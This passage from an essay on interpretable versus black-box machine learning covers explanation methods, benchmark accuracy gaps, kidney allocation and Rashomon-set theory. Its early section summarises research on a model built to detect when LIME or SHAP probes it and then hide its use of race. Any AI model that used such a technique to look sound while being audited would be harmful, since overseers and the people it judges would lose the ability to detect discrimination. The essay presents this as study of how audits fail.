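LIME and SHAP work by running the model on altered copies of real records, and many of these copies describe unrealistic people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They wrote a racist model that labelled defendants high-risk if they were African-American and low-risk otherwise, and a harmless model that used only an invented input unrelated to race. They then trained a random forest to tell real records from altered copies, so that the combined program applied the racist model to the real records and the harmless one to the copies.

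"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a program that uses a racist model to judge real people but switches to a harmless model, based on an invented input, when an explanation method probes it. The paper tests the program on records of 6,172 defendants from Florida. LIME ranked the invented input as most important for every defendant in the test set, although the program's predictions always matched the racist model's. SHAP was harder to fool. A program designed to fool LIME did not fool it, and one designed for SHAP kept race out of first place for 84 percent of defendants while matching the racist model in 91 percent of cases. When the harmless model used two invented inputs, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67 percent. On German credit records, where the hidden input was gender, the attack succeeded for 91 percent of applicants against LIME and 85 percent against SHAP.

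Slack and colleagues designed these models to deceive, so their results show that an explanation can't establish that a model is sound when its owner has a reason to hide its flaws, as a party to a lawsuit might. The percentages don't measure how often explanations mislead people about honestly built models. Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but Günther and colleagues also cite newer attacks and evidence that outsiders find it hard to audit local explanations afterwards. This deception would not work with a published point score, because the court would apply the score itself. A point score can still discriminate through inputs correlated with race, though readers can see those inputs.

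Part of this weakness also affects models that weren't built to deceive. SHAP's averages include a model's predictions for people who couldn't exist, which nobody checks. Günther and colleagues proved an extreme case, in which two inputs are always equal in real data. Even if the model is a simple grid of constant values with a known average of zero, nothing about its predictions for real records can be inferred from its SHAP values, because those values also depend on combinations that never occur.

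### When explanation methods disagree

A bank that doubts one explanation method can try another, but the second may give a different answer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

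Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in largely opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is an input. For photographs, it depended on the size of the region each method scored. The rankings from LIME and SHAP, which both scored large patches, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. On the tabular data, disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. This fits the theory that explanations become less reliable as models become more complex.

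Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. For the linear model g above, a gradient method gives each input 0.75, which is how fast the output changes with that input. SHAP gives it 0.375, which is how far the input moved this prediction from the average. Both figures are correct, but people need to know which one they want, and few do. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

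*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more often, with an adjustable level of disagreement. A bank using such a model would less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement would not show that the explanations were correct, since two methods can give the same wrong explanation.

An explanation that agrees with the model can also mislead people about the world. A model might detect fever using a forehead thermometer, whose readings rise in a hot room, and a second thermometer that measures only the room. The room's temperature has nothing to do with whether a patient has a fever, but a good model will subtract it to correct the forehead reading. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual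 explanations all assign importance to suppressors. This describes the model correctly, because the model does use the second thermometer, but a doctor would be wrong to infer that hot rooms are linked to fever. Someone who read the weights of an interpretable linear model could make the same mistake, so Rudin's remedy does not remove this problem.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

One of the main reasons to explain a model is to catch it relying on something irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post-hoc explanations can do this, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a network could recognise the class by that cue. They counted a network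 as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the network's answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time.

When the investigators knew the cue and examined images that contained it, saliency maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but worked less well for the blur. The maps also sometimes marked a cue in networks that did not rely on it. When the investigators pretended not to know the cue and examined only ordinary images, none of the methods could reliably tell the faulty networks from sound ones.

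Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants detect the faulty models unless they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Even then, only one method helped, and only when the shortcuts involved visible cues. That method measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect a particular shortcut.

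*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure to challenge the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown cues. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection, since a measurable difference between explanations doesn't help people who don't notice it.

These findings suggest that Rudin conceded too much when she wrote that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the network that relied on the word "portable" in X-rays. Somebody would have had to look at the right images and recognise the word as a problem. With structured data, an additive model makes such problems easier to spot. The pneumonia researchers did not need to suspect chronic lung disease in advance, because its curve was among the model's plots. An X-ray network has no comparable set of curves, so for images the experiment shows a weakness in post-hoc explanations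 but does not show that an interpretable model would do better.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

Counterfactual explanations avoid many of these difficulties, because running the model once on the changed input is enough to confirm one. But a correct explanation may still be bad advice, because a bank doesn't know which change would be easiest for a loan applicant, as Rudin argues. The usual method looks for the record closest to the applicant's that gets the opposite decision, and someone has to choose how to measure closeness.

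For instance, the bank might divide each change by the typical spread among its applicants, say $10,000 for debt and $400 for weekly pay. Cutting debt by $5,000 then counts as a distance of 0.5 and earning $500 more a week as 1.25, so the bank recommends cutting the debt. An applicant who already has a better-paid job offer would have preferred to hear about the pay option. The bank could ask every applicant how hard each change would be, but Rudin considers this information very difficult to collect. Sending several counterfactuals would help, but the applicant could still choose only from those the bank selected. With a short rule list, she could see every route to approval and judge for herself which was easiest.

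A counterfactual may also no longer apply by the time the applicant acts on it. Günther and colleagues found that the nearest counterfactual is informative even for very complex models, because every record closer to the applicant's must have the same verdict as hers. But real software usually searches for a close record without proving that it is the closest, and such a counterfactual guarantees only the verdict for that exact record. While the applicant spends a year paying down her balances, her accounts and her last inquiry get older, so she returns with a record that the bank never tested. Under the rule list from the first section, she can see that older accounts and still lower balances would do no harm. Under the ensemble, she can't be sure unless the bank also tests many records near the one it recommends and suggests only changes that lead to approval in all of them.

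## Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

For yes-or-no predictions about people, such as loan default, re-arrest or hospital readmission, careful comparisons have mostly found an accuracy gap of around one percentage point or less between interpretable models and the best black boxes. The gap is larger for some other kinds of prediction, and since 2025 a new type of neural network has beaten both interpretable models and older black boxes on standard tests.

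### What a fair comparison needs

Most training algorithms have settings, such as how deep a tree may grow, and tuning them usually improves predictions. Researchers who tune only the method they are promoting will exaggerate its advantage, so a fair comparison tunes the interpretable and black-box models with equal effort. Both models also need access to the same inputs during training. A sparse model may end up using only a few of them, but if the rest were unavailable, its extra errors may come from missing information rather than its simple form.

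Small differences in accuracy can also be due to chance. Suppose researchers hold back a fifth of the 10,459 people in the FICO loan data for testing. A model that classifies 72 percent of them correctly has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. Testing two models on the same people measures the difference between them more precisely than it measures either score, but a one-point lead on a single test of this size is still weak evidence that one model is better. Repeating the test on different splits of the data helps show whether the lead is consistent.

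The hardest requirement to meet is a stated measure of interpretability. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, attribute much of the dispute over the trade-off to the lack of an objective measure. They asked people to rate how well they understood each column in two datasets. From the ten most useful columns, they kept the five that people understood best, and the resulting models still classified well. But understanding the columns is only part of understanding a model, and most accuracy studies measure neither and just label certain types of model interpretable.

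### Recidivism

Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, studied 33,796 people released from American prisons in 1994 and predicted six outcomes, from any new arrest to an arrest for fatal violence. Scoring systems built by their own algorithm were about as accurate as the black-box models they tested. Two older decision-tree algorithms, CART and C5.0, were less accurate, although their trees are usually considered interpretable. Poor results from one interpretable method therefore don't show that interpretable models are less accurate in general.

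Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years. A logistic regression with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was right 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS and 65.2 percent for a nonlinear black box with seven inputs.

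Rudin reports a similar result for a rule list that her group's CORELS algorithm learned from Broward County data. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Matching COMPAS shows that courts don't need to buy a secret score, but it is little evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. Comparisons with trained black boxes are better evidence, and Wang, Han and colleagues, including Rudin, made them in 2023 with data from Florida and Kentucky. According to *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*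 (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025), interpretable models predicted recidivism just as well as black boxes in that study.

Rudin's group produced much of this evidence, but Dressel and Farid reached the same conclusion independently. Each of their three models misclassified about a third of the defendants, and adding inputs or complexity didn't improve accuracy.

### The FICO challenge

Entrants in the 2018 FICO challenge were supposed to build a black box model of loan default and explain it. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead. It groups the 23 inputs into about ten themes, such as delinquency, gives each theme its own small additive model, and combines their results into a final risk. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Radin (2019) write that the team first tried several methods, from classical statistics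 to deep neural networks. The methods differed in accuracy by less than 1 percent, which was within the margin of error.

The judges gave first prize to a team from IBM, which had also submitted a readable model made of if-then rules. The two approval rules in the first section come from the same line of work. The judges considered clarity of explanation as well as accuracy, so IBM's win isn't evidence that its rules predicted best. The Duke team's own comparison is more informative, but it covers only one dataset, which FICO had already cleaned and condensed into meaningful columns. One of those columns, the external risk estimate, is itself a prediction, so part of the difficult work had been done before any of the teams started.

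### Medicine

The broadest medical evidence comes from *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models* (Christodoulou et al., 2019). It covers 71 studies with 282 comparisons between logistic regression and methods such as random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs.

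Machine learning's advantage over logistic regression depended on the quality of the comparison. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning was clearly better, by an average margin equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. Weak testing procedures could therefore account for much of the apparent benefit of complex models.

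The 95 percent confidence interval around the zero difference is wide. If logistic regression scores 0.75, machine learning could score anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.78, and a difference of 0.03 can matter in a hospital. Christodoulou and colleagues also counted single decision trees as machine learning, so the comparison isn't purely between interpretable models and black boxes. The median sample was 1,250 patients, which is little data for a complex model. Some flexibility did improve accuracy in the pneumonia data, which had more than ten times as many patients, but an additive model provided most of that improvement.

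### When people can improve the data

All these studies compare models on fixed datasets, but Rudin argues that on real projects people keep improving the data. If an interpretable model makes this easier, it may end up more accurate than a black box that initially scored slightly better.

Her example is the New York power grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, results from a new manhole inspection programme and records of electrical cables going back to the 1890s. These sources were hard to combine and contained errors, and correcting the errors improved the predictions more than any choice of algorithm did. The most accurate predictors were sparse models that used inputs the team had constructed while working on the data.

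This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as conclusive. But it comes from a single project, and no parallel team used black boxes and post-hoc explanations to clean the same records. People could also train a black box on the records after a readable model has helped correct them.

### Additive models on the largest benchmark

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continually updated benchmark for structured data. It uses only 51 of the 1,053 datasets examined from earlier studies. The excluded datasets included duplicates, artificial tasks and tables with errors that revealed the answer. *TabArena* tests most methods with their default settings and 200 random alternatives, and repeats every test on several splits of the data.

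One of the methods is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a generalized additive model developed from the one in the pneumonia study. It trains many small trees, each using only one input or one pair of inputs. Adding up all the trees for an input gives a single curve that people can read. Gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost also add up many trees, but each tree can combine several inputs, so the sum can't be separated into a curve for each input.

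TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected 10 wins for every loss, and the scale is set so that a random forest with default settings scores 1,000 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues published the full table of 99 entries in *TabAbax* at the end of October 2026. They built a competing neural network, so they had no obvious stake in how EBMs compared with boosted trees. The table below gives each method's best entry, and its third column is calculated from the Elo ratings.

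| Method | Elo | Expected wins against EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 1,561 | 85% | 12.7% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 70% | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 65% | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

EBMs rank above random forests and far above linear models, but they lose to boosted trees about two times in three. A fair comparison requires tuning both models. With default settings, XGBoost and the EBM score almost the same (1,209 and 1,192 points), so someone who compared a tuned EBM with an untuned XGBoost would conclude that the interpretable model was better.

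Much of the EBM's deficit comes from regression, predicting a quantity instead of a category. On the 13 regression datasets, its average rank among the 99 entries is 65th, against 41st for XGBoost. On the other 38 datasets, where the task is to predict a category, the averages work out to about 52nd and 45th. Most high-stakes decisions in this debate rest on predicting a category, such as whether someone will default.

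Elo counts wins regardless of margin, so the size of the gaps is visible only in the results for individual datasets. Erickson and colleagues reported these results for the 2025 version of the benchmark as AUC scores after tuning.

| Prediction | Linear | EBM | XGBoost | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower falls seriously behind | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| Diabetes patient returns to hospital | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
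| Customer leaves a bank | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.874 |
| Blood donor gives again | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Employee's access request succeeds | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

On the loan data, the best black box correctly ranks two more pairs than the EBM out of every 1,000, where each pair has one borrower who fell behind and one who didn't. Scores vary by about that much between splits of the data. On the blood donor data, a plain linear model is practically tied for first.

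The gap is wider for access requests, where most of the columns are codes for departments, managers and job roles, which are hardly the naturally meaningful features that Rudin's claim requires. It is wider still for predicting the noise an aircraft wing makes in a wind tunnel. The EBM's typical error there is 1.9 decibels, compared with 1.4 for XGBoost and 1.1 for the best method, an early version of TabPFN. These columns are physical measurements with clear meanings, so the result counts against a general claim about structured data. However, the measurements act in combination and the outcome contains little randomness, whereas whether a person defaults depends on much that no record contains.

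Improvability can exaggerate small differences. On the loan data, the best method's AUC is 0.002 higher than the EBM's, which lowers the error (the distance from a perfect AUC of 1) by only 1.5 percent. On a dataset of failing truck parts, the EBM scores 0.991 and the best method 0.993, and the same difference lowers the error by about 22 percent. An average improvability of 20.6 percent therefore doesn't mean that a bank would cut its mistakes by a fifth.

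The EBM entries are also harder to read than the name suggests. Erickson and colleagues train eight copies of each model on different parts of the data, and the best entry also combines several settings. Their settings allow nearly one pairwise term per input. For a table with 23 columns, somebody would have to merge the copies before a reader could study the 23 curves and about 22 two-way charts. A five-item point score would be much easier to use but would probably be less accurate. TabArena has no entry for point scores or short rule lists, so it measures how much accuracy is lost by using additive models, but not by using extremely simple ones.

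Other comparisons of additive models are more favourable. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, with 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there was no strict trade-off on structured data. In the insurance study, Laub and colleagues built an additive model with a small neural network for each input or pair of inputs, and it outperformed the alternatives in most of their tests. Both findings are consistent with TabArena's, because boosted trees can still perform better in most comparisons without a strict trade-off, and Laub and colleagues were testing their own design.

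### A stronger kind of black box

Until recently, boosted trees were the leading black-box models for structured data. TabPFN, a newer alternative, is a neural network of the type used in language models. Its makers train it once, on artificial tables generated from random cause-and-effect relationships. They trained version 2 on about 130 million of these tables, according to Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*. A bank, for example, can give the network its table of past borrowers and a new applicant's record, and get a prediction without any further training.

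Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported that the model beat XGBoost on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows and on 87 percent of larger ones. These figures overstate the lead over a tuned competitor because XGBoost had its default settings. But on the October 2026 leaderboard, a version of TabPFN-2.5 with extra training on real tables still leads tuned XGBoost by about 200 points. That version has fallen to 15th place, while TabPFN-3.5 is fourth. The top ten entries are all networks of this general type.

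These networks are black boxes. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and each prediction also depends on the past cases that the user supplies. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, note that attempts to interpret such models have mostly been post hoc. They examined TabPFN version 2 while it learned the formula z = a × b + c, and could read the intermediate product a × b from its middle layers. This is progress, but it is still far from helping an applicant understand why they were refused.

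Zhang and colleagues simulated data that followed a linear formula with only a few relevant inputs, the case that LASSO, a standard method, was designed for. TabPFN, one of the new networks, sometimes predicted better than LASSO on these data. A black box can apparently have an advantage even when the true pattern is simple, because it makes better use of a small sample. This weakens a common defence of simple models, that they are best at finding simple patterns.

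Standard benchmarks may overstate how well these models perform in practice. TabArena splits cases into training and test sets at random, but a hospital uses its model on later patients, and perhaps in a new building. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes datasets that test models on later periods or unfamiliar groups. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports the best overall score on BeyondArena, but tuned conventional neural networks still do better on the grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets. Those networks are also black boxes, so this result doesn't favor interpretable models. The gap between simple and complex models may still be smaller on such data. Ratings reported by Cheng and colleagues imply that tuned XGBoost would beat a tuned linear model about 72 percent of the time on BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets, compared with 89 percent on TabArena, although the TabArena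 figure includes regression, where linear models struggle most.

### Kidneys that are hard to place

An average does not show where the extra errors fall. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) studied this in the allocation of donated kidneys in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*. American organ agencies offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30 percent of recovered kidneys never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate while the agency works down the list. An agency can offer a kidney out of sequence to save it, but this is unfair to the patients it skips. Pollack and colleagues therefore predicted whether anyone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers.

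The study used 100,674 kidneys for training and another 21,574 for testing. Its interpretable system has two parts, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest. Each part calculates a range for the probability of early acceptance. Keeping a kidney in sequence when nobody will accept it early counts as an error of 1, and sending an easily placed kidney out of sequence counts as 0.5. With these weights, a kidney should stay in sequence if its probability of early acceptance is at least two-thirds. Each part decides only when its whole range lies on one side of that threshold. If one part abstains, the other decides. If both abstain or they contradict each other, the kidney goes to further review, which XGBoost performed in the study in place of a human.

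| Kidneys | Share | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of XGBoost | Average cost of rules | Average cost of XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts agree | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree decides | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set decides | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Left undecided | 6.5% | | 70.4% | | 0.202 |
| All | 100% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 0.143 | 0.131 |

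Overall, the system is 1.3 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, and its errors cost 9.1 percent more. These figures include XGBoost's decisions on the kidneys the rules left undecided, so they measure a mixture of the two. The rules did almost as well as XGBoost on the large majority of kidneys, and about two-thirds of the additional cost comes from the 14.2 percent on which only one part of the system produced a decision.

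This suggests a better way to divide the kidneys between the rules and XGBoost than the one in the study. On kidneys that only the tree decided, the rules were right little more than half the time, and XGBoost did much better. If every kidney that only one part decided also went to XGBoost, most of the accuracy gap would disappear, but about a fifth of all kidneys would have no readable decision. XGBoost was also least accurate on the kidneys that only one part decided, so some of them may be unpredictable.

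Pollack and colleagues treat the claim that interpretability reduces accuracy as well known, but their comparison may overstate the loss. Their tree comes from CART, the 1984 algorithm that also did poorly on the prison data. They didn't test an EBM or a modern algorithm that searches for the best possible small tree. But they didn't test TabPFN either, and a stronger black box could widen the gap again.

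### When a gap is large enough to matter

A difference of 1.3 points matters when errors can mean lost kidneys. The test set contains 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that agencies had discarded. XGBoost would have marked 2,079 of them for faster placement and the interpretable system 1,920, which is 159 fewer. Some of those 159 would probably have reached a patient. In lending, two extra correct rankings in 1,000 would hardly change any applicant's prospects, though a bank with millions of customers might notice the difference in its profits.

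Comparing models by their test scores also assumes that the inputs are correct. Rudin considers a form with 130 answers, like the one behind COMPAS, and supposes that clerks get 1 percent of them wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of the forms contain at least one, compared with 3 percent of forms with three answers. Many of those mistakes won't change the prediction, but a lead of a percentage point or less measured on clean records could disappear in practice.

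Finally, the kidney models predict what surgeons accepted in the past, which may not be what they should accept now, so a more accurate model may not lead to better decisions. Because the interpretable system consists of rules, Pollack and colleagues were able to have an AI agent compare the 113 rules that led to verdicts with the medical literature. The agent proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight sends kidneys out of sequence if the donor's creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, was very high, even when the organ's overall quality score was good. Recent studies suggest that such injuries need not shorten the life of a transplanted kidney. Doctors have not yet checked the agent's judgement. If it is right, part of XGBoost's higher score comes from reproducing an outdated practice more closely, and correcting the rule would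 improve the interpretable system's decisions but lower its accuracy on past data.

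## Why can a simple model match a complex one, and how is it found?

Rudin's explanation for the small accuracy gaps is that the Rashomon set is large and varied, so it probably contains a simple model. Finding that model is a separate and much harder problem, because the number of candidates is enormous.

### How many models fit equally well

Suppose two equally good models give different predictions for 100 of the 1,000 people in a test. For each of those 100, one model is right and the other is wrong, and which one is right is like a coin toss. The difference between the models' scores therefore has a standard error of √100 = 10 people, or 1 percentage point of accuracy. A lead smaller than that is almost no evidence that one model is better, and an analyst would need a lead of about two points to be reasonably confident.

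In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave it a formal definition. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L̂(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, where loss is a measure of error, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin θ, the Rashomon set is:

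R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

If the best tree misclassifies 28 percent of the training cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 29 percent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set. If 1,000 trees out of 100,000 are in the set, the ratio is 1 percent. For a class with infinitely many members, such as linear models, the analyst calculates the ratio from volumes instead of counts. The result then depends partly on how the analyst chooses to measure volume.

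The models in a Rashomon set can differ greatly. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted several kinds of model to the FICO loan data and measured how much each model's loss rose when they scrambled a single input. The support vector machine in the table is a black box that separates defaulters from other borrowers with a curved boundary. The two-layer additive model is the same kind as the Duke team's entry in the FICO challenge.

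| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Inquiries in six months | Share of revolving limit owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The accuracies vary by about two points between test splits, so these results don't clearly show which model is most accurate. But the boosted trees depend heavily on the external risk estimate, which the additive model hardly needs, and logistic regression depends most on an input that the additive model does not need.

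### From many good models to a simple one

Suppose that 1 percent of the models in a complex class are good and that simple models are scattered through the class at random. The chance that 459 simple models all fall outside the good 1 percent is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1 percent, so at least one is almost certainly good. Semenova and colleagues proved a result of this kind but called the set-up artificial, since nobody picks a simple class at random. Point scores and short trees may be concentrated in a part of the class with no good models.

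Their main argument replaces luck with assumptions about distance. It runs as follows:

1. Take a complex class and a simple class inside it, for example linear models with any coefficients and point scores with a few whole-number ones.
2. Measure the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ across the possible inputs.
3. Assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that two models at distance δ never differ in loss by more than K × δ, for some fixed number K.
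4. Assume that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ.
5. Assume that the Rashomon set has room for B separate balls, where a ball contains every model within δ of its centre and the centres are more than 2δ apart.
6. Each centre is a good model, so by assumption 4 its ball contains a simple model. The ball lies inside the Rashomon set, so the simple model is good too. Since the balls don't overlap, there are at least B different simple models that are also good.

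Mathematicians call the largest possible B a packing number, which gives the "packing argument" its name. Smoothness guarantees that the balls around the better models fit inside the set. For example, if K is 1, θ is 0.02 and δ is 0.005, any model whose loss is within 0.015 of the best has its whole ball inside the set. The number of wrong verdicts is not smooth in this sense, because a tiny change in a predicted risk can flip a verdict. The theorem therefore suits losses that score the predicted probability itself.

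The conclusion depends mostly on Assumption 4. It applies to the best complex model too, so that model must have a simple neighbour whose loss is at most K × δ higher. If K × δ is within the margin, at least one good simple model exists, however few other good models there are. A large Rashomon set adds more good simple models. It also helps if only some good models have simple neighbours, because a large and varied set is more likely to include one that does. But someone still has to show that the simple class comes close enough to the complex one.

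Rudin and colleagues consider this reasonable for trees, partly because any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. That equivalence is weak support, because the single tree that reproduces the bank's 100-tree ensemble might be 300 tests deep, which doesn't show that any tree with five tests performs nearly as well. Their experiment is better support. They found a tree with seven end points that classifies about 72 percent of the FICO cases correctly, similar to the black boxes in their comparison.

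Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest an indirect sign. If several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for an interpretable model is probably worth the effort. This is a sensible way to decide whether to search, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

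Experiments on 52 public datasets used trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree to test what happens as a class of models grows. In all 52, the best model's error at first fell while the Rashomon ratio rose or stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, the error hardly changed and the ratio fell, because additional complexity mostly added bad models to the class.

### How noise favours simpler models

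The packing argument doesn't explain why Rashomon sets should be large in lending, medicine or criminal justice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes their size to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the recorded facts don't determine. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job next spring, which can't be in any record made on the day of his release.

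The argument starts with how noise affects a model's measured error. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and chance then flips 20 percent of the outcomes. The model is now wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26 percent of cases. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. Semenova and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between the two whose main term is proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the largest variance among the good models and n is the number of training cases. If σ² rises as in the example, that term grows by 46 percent.

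A careful analyst notices the gap when she tests her models on cases held back from training, and chooses a simpler class of models. To check this, the researchers added noise to four real datasets and used held-back cases to choose the depth of a decision tree. The more noise they added, the shallower the best tree became.

Finally, simpler model classes have higher Rashomon ratios. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this for fully grown trees with yes-or-no inputs, under two main assumptions. Every end point of every good tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and some inputs must be too weak to produce a good tree on their own. They also calculated ratios for trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and the ratios fell as the models became more complex. If the analyst's chosen class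 has a high ratio, she can hope, by the packing argument, to find a good model in an even simpler class.

The last step is weaker than it looks, because the Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best in their own class. A class whose only model is useless has the highest possible ratio, 1. The argument's link to accuracy comes from the analyst's tests on held-back cases, since she moves to a simpler class only if it predicts at least as well. None of the steps shows that the simplification continues until a person can read the model. In the same experiments, noise also reduced the best number of trees in a boosted ensemble, but an ensemble cut from 300 trees to 100 is still a black box.

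Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. In one, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets and listed every good sparse tree of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with noise. They also tended to disagree with one another more, except on the FICO data, perhaps because it was already so noisy.

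### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Breiman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Rashomon effect. He thought analysts face an "Occam dilemma", in which they must give up either simplicity or accuracy, and wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman's Rashomon effect undermines the dilemma, because a large Rashomon effect and a steep trade-off between simplicity and accuracy should not occur together.

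Rudin suspects that Breiman saw a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy because he was thinking of only two kinds of simple model. One was the linear model, in which risk must rise or fall in a straight line with age, even though the risk of re-arrest drops and then levels off. The other was the decision tree produced by CART, a 1984 algorithm he helped to invent. CART chooses the most useful first test, then the most useful next one, and never revises earlier choices. If borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds, for example, and neither condition predicts anything alone, CART has no basis for choosing either as the first test, although a small tree that tested both would be perfect. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin objects that he was grading CART rather than decision trees in general, though she accepts that he could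 hardly have done better with the computers of 1984.

Bruce Hoadley, a contemporary of Breiman's who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, found that models with anywhere from 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on his test sample. His additive scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this result an exception, but Rudin would have expected it and calls it the norm. Hoadley's report covers only one dataset, and his company sold such scorecards, so the later benchmarks are better evidence for Rudin's view.

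This dispute is partly about which models count as simple. Breiman was largely right about linear models, which perform far worse on broad benchmarks. Rudin also counts additive models and carefully optimized trees as simple, and these do much better. But someone who wants a model that fits on an index card might find a 20-curve additive model no simpler than the methods Breiman had in mind.

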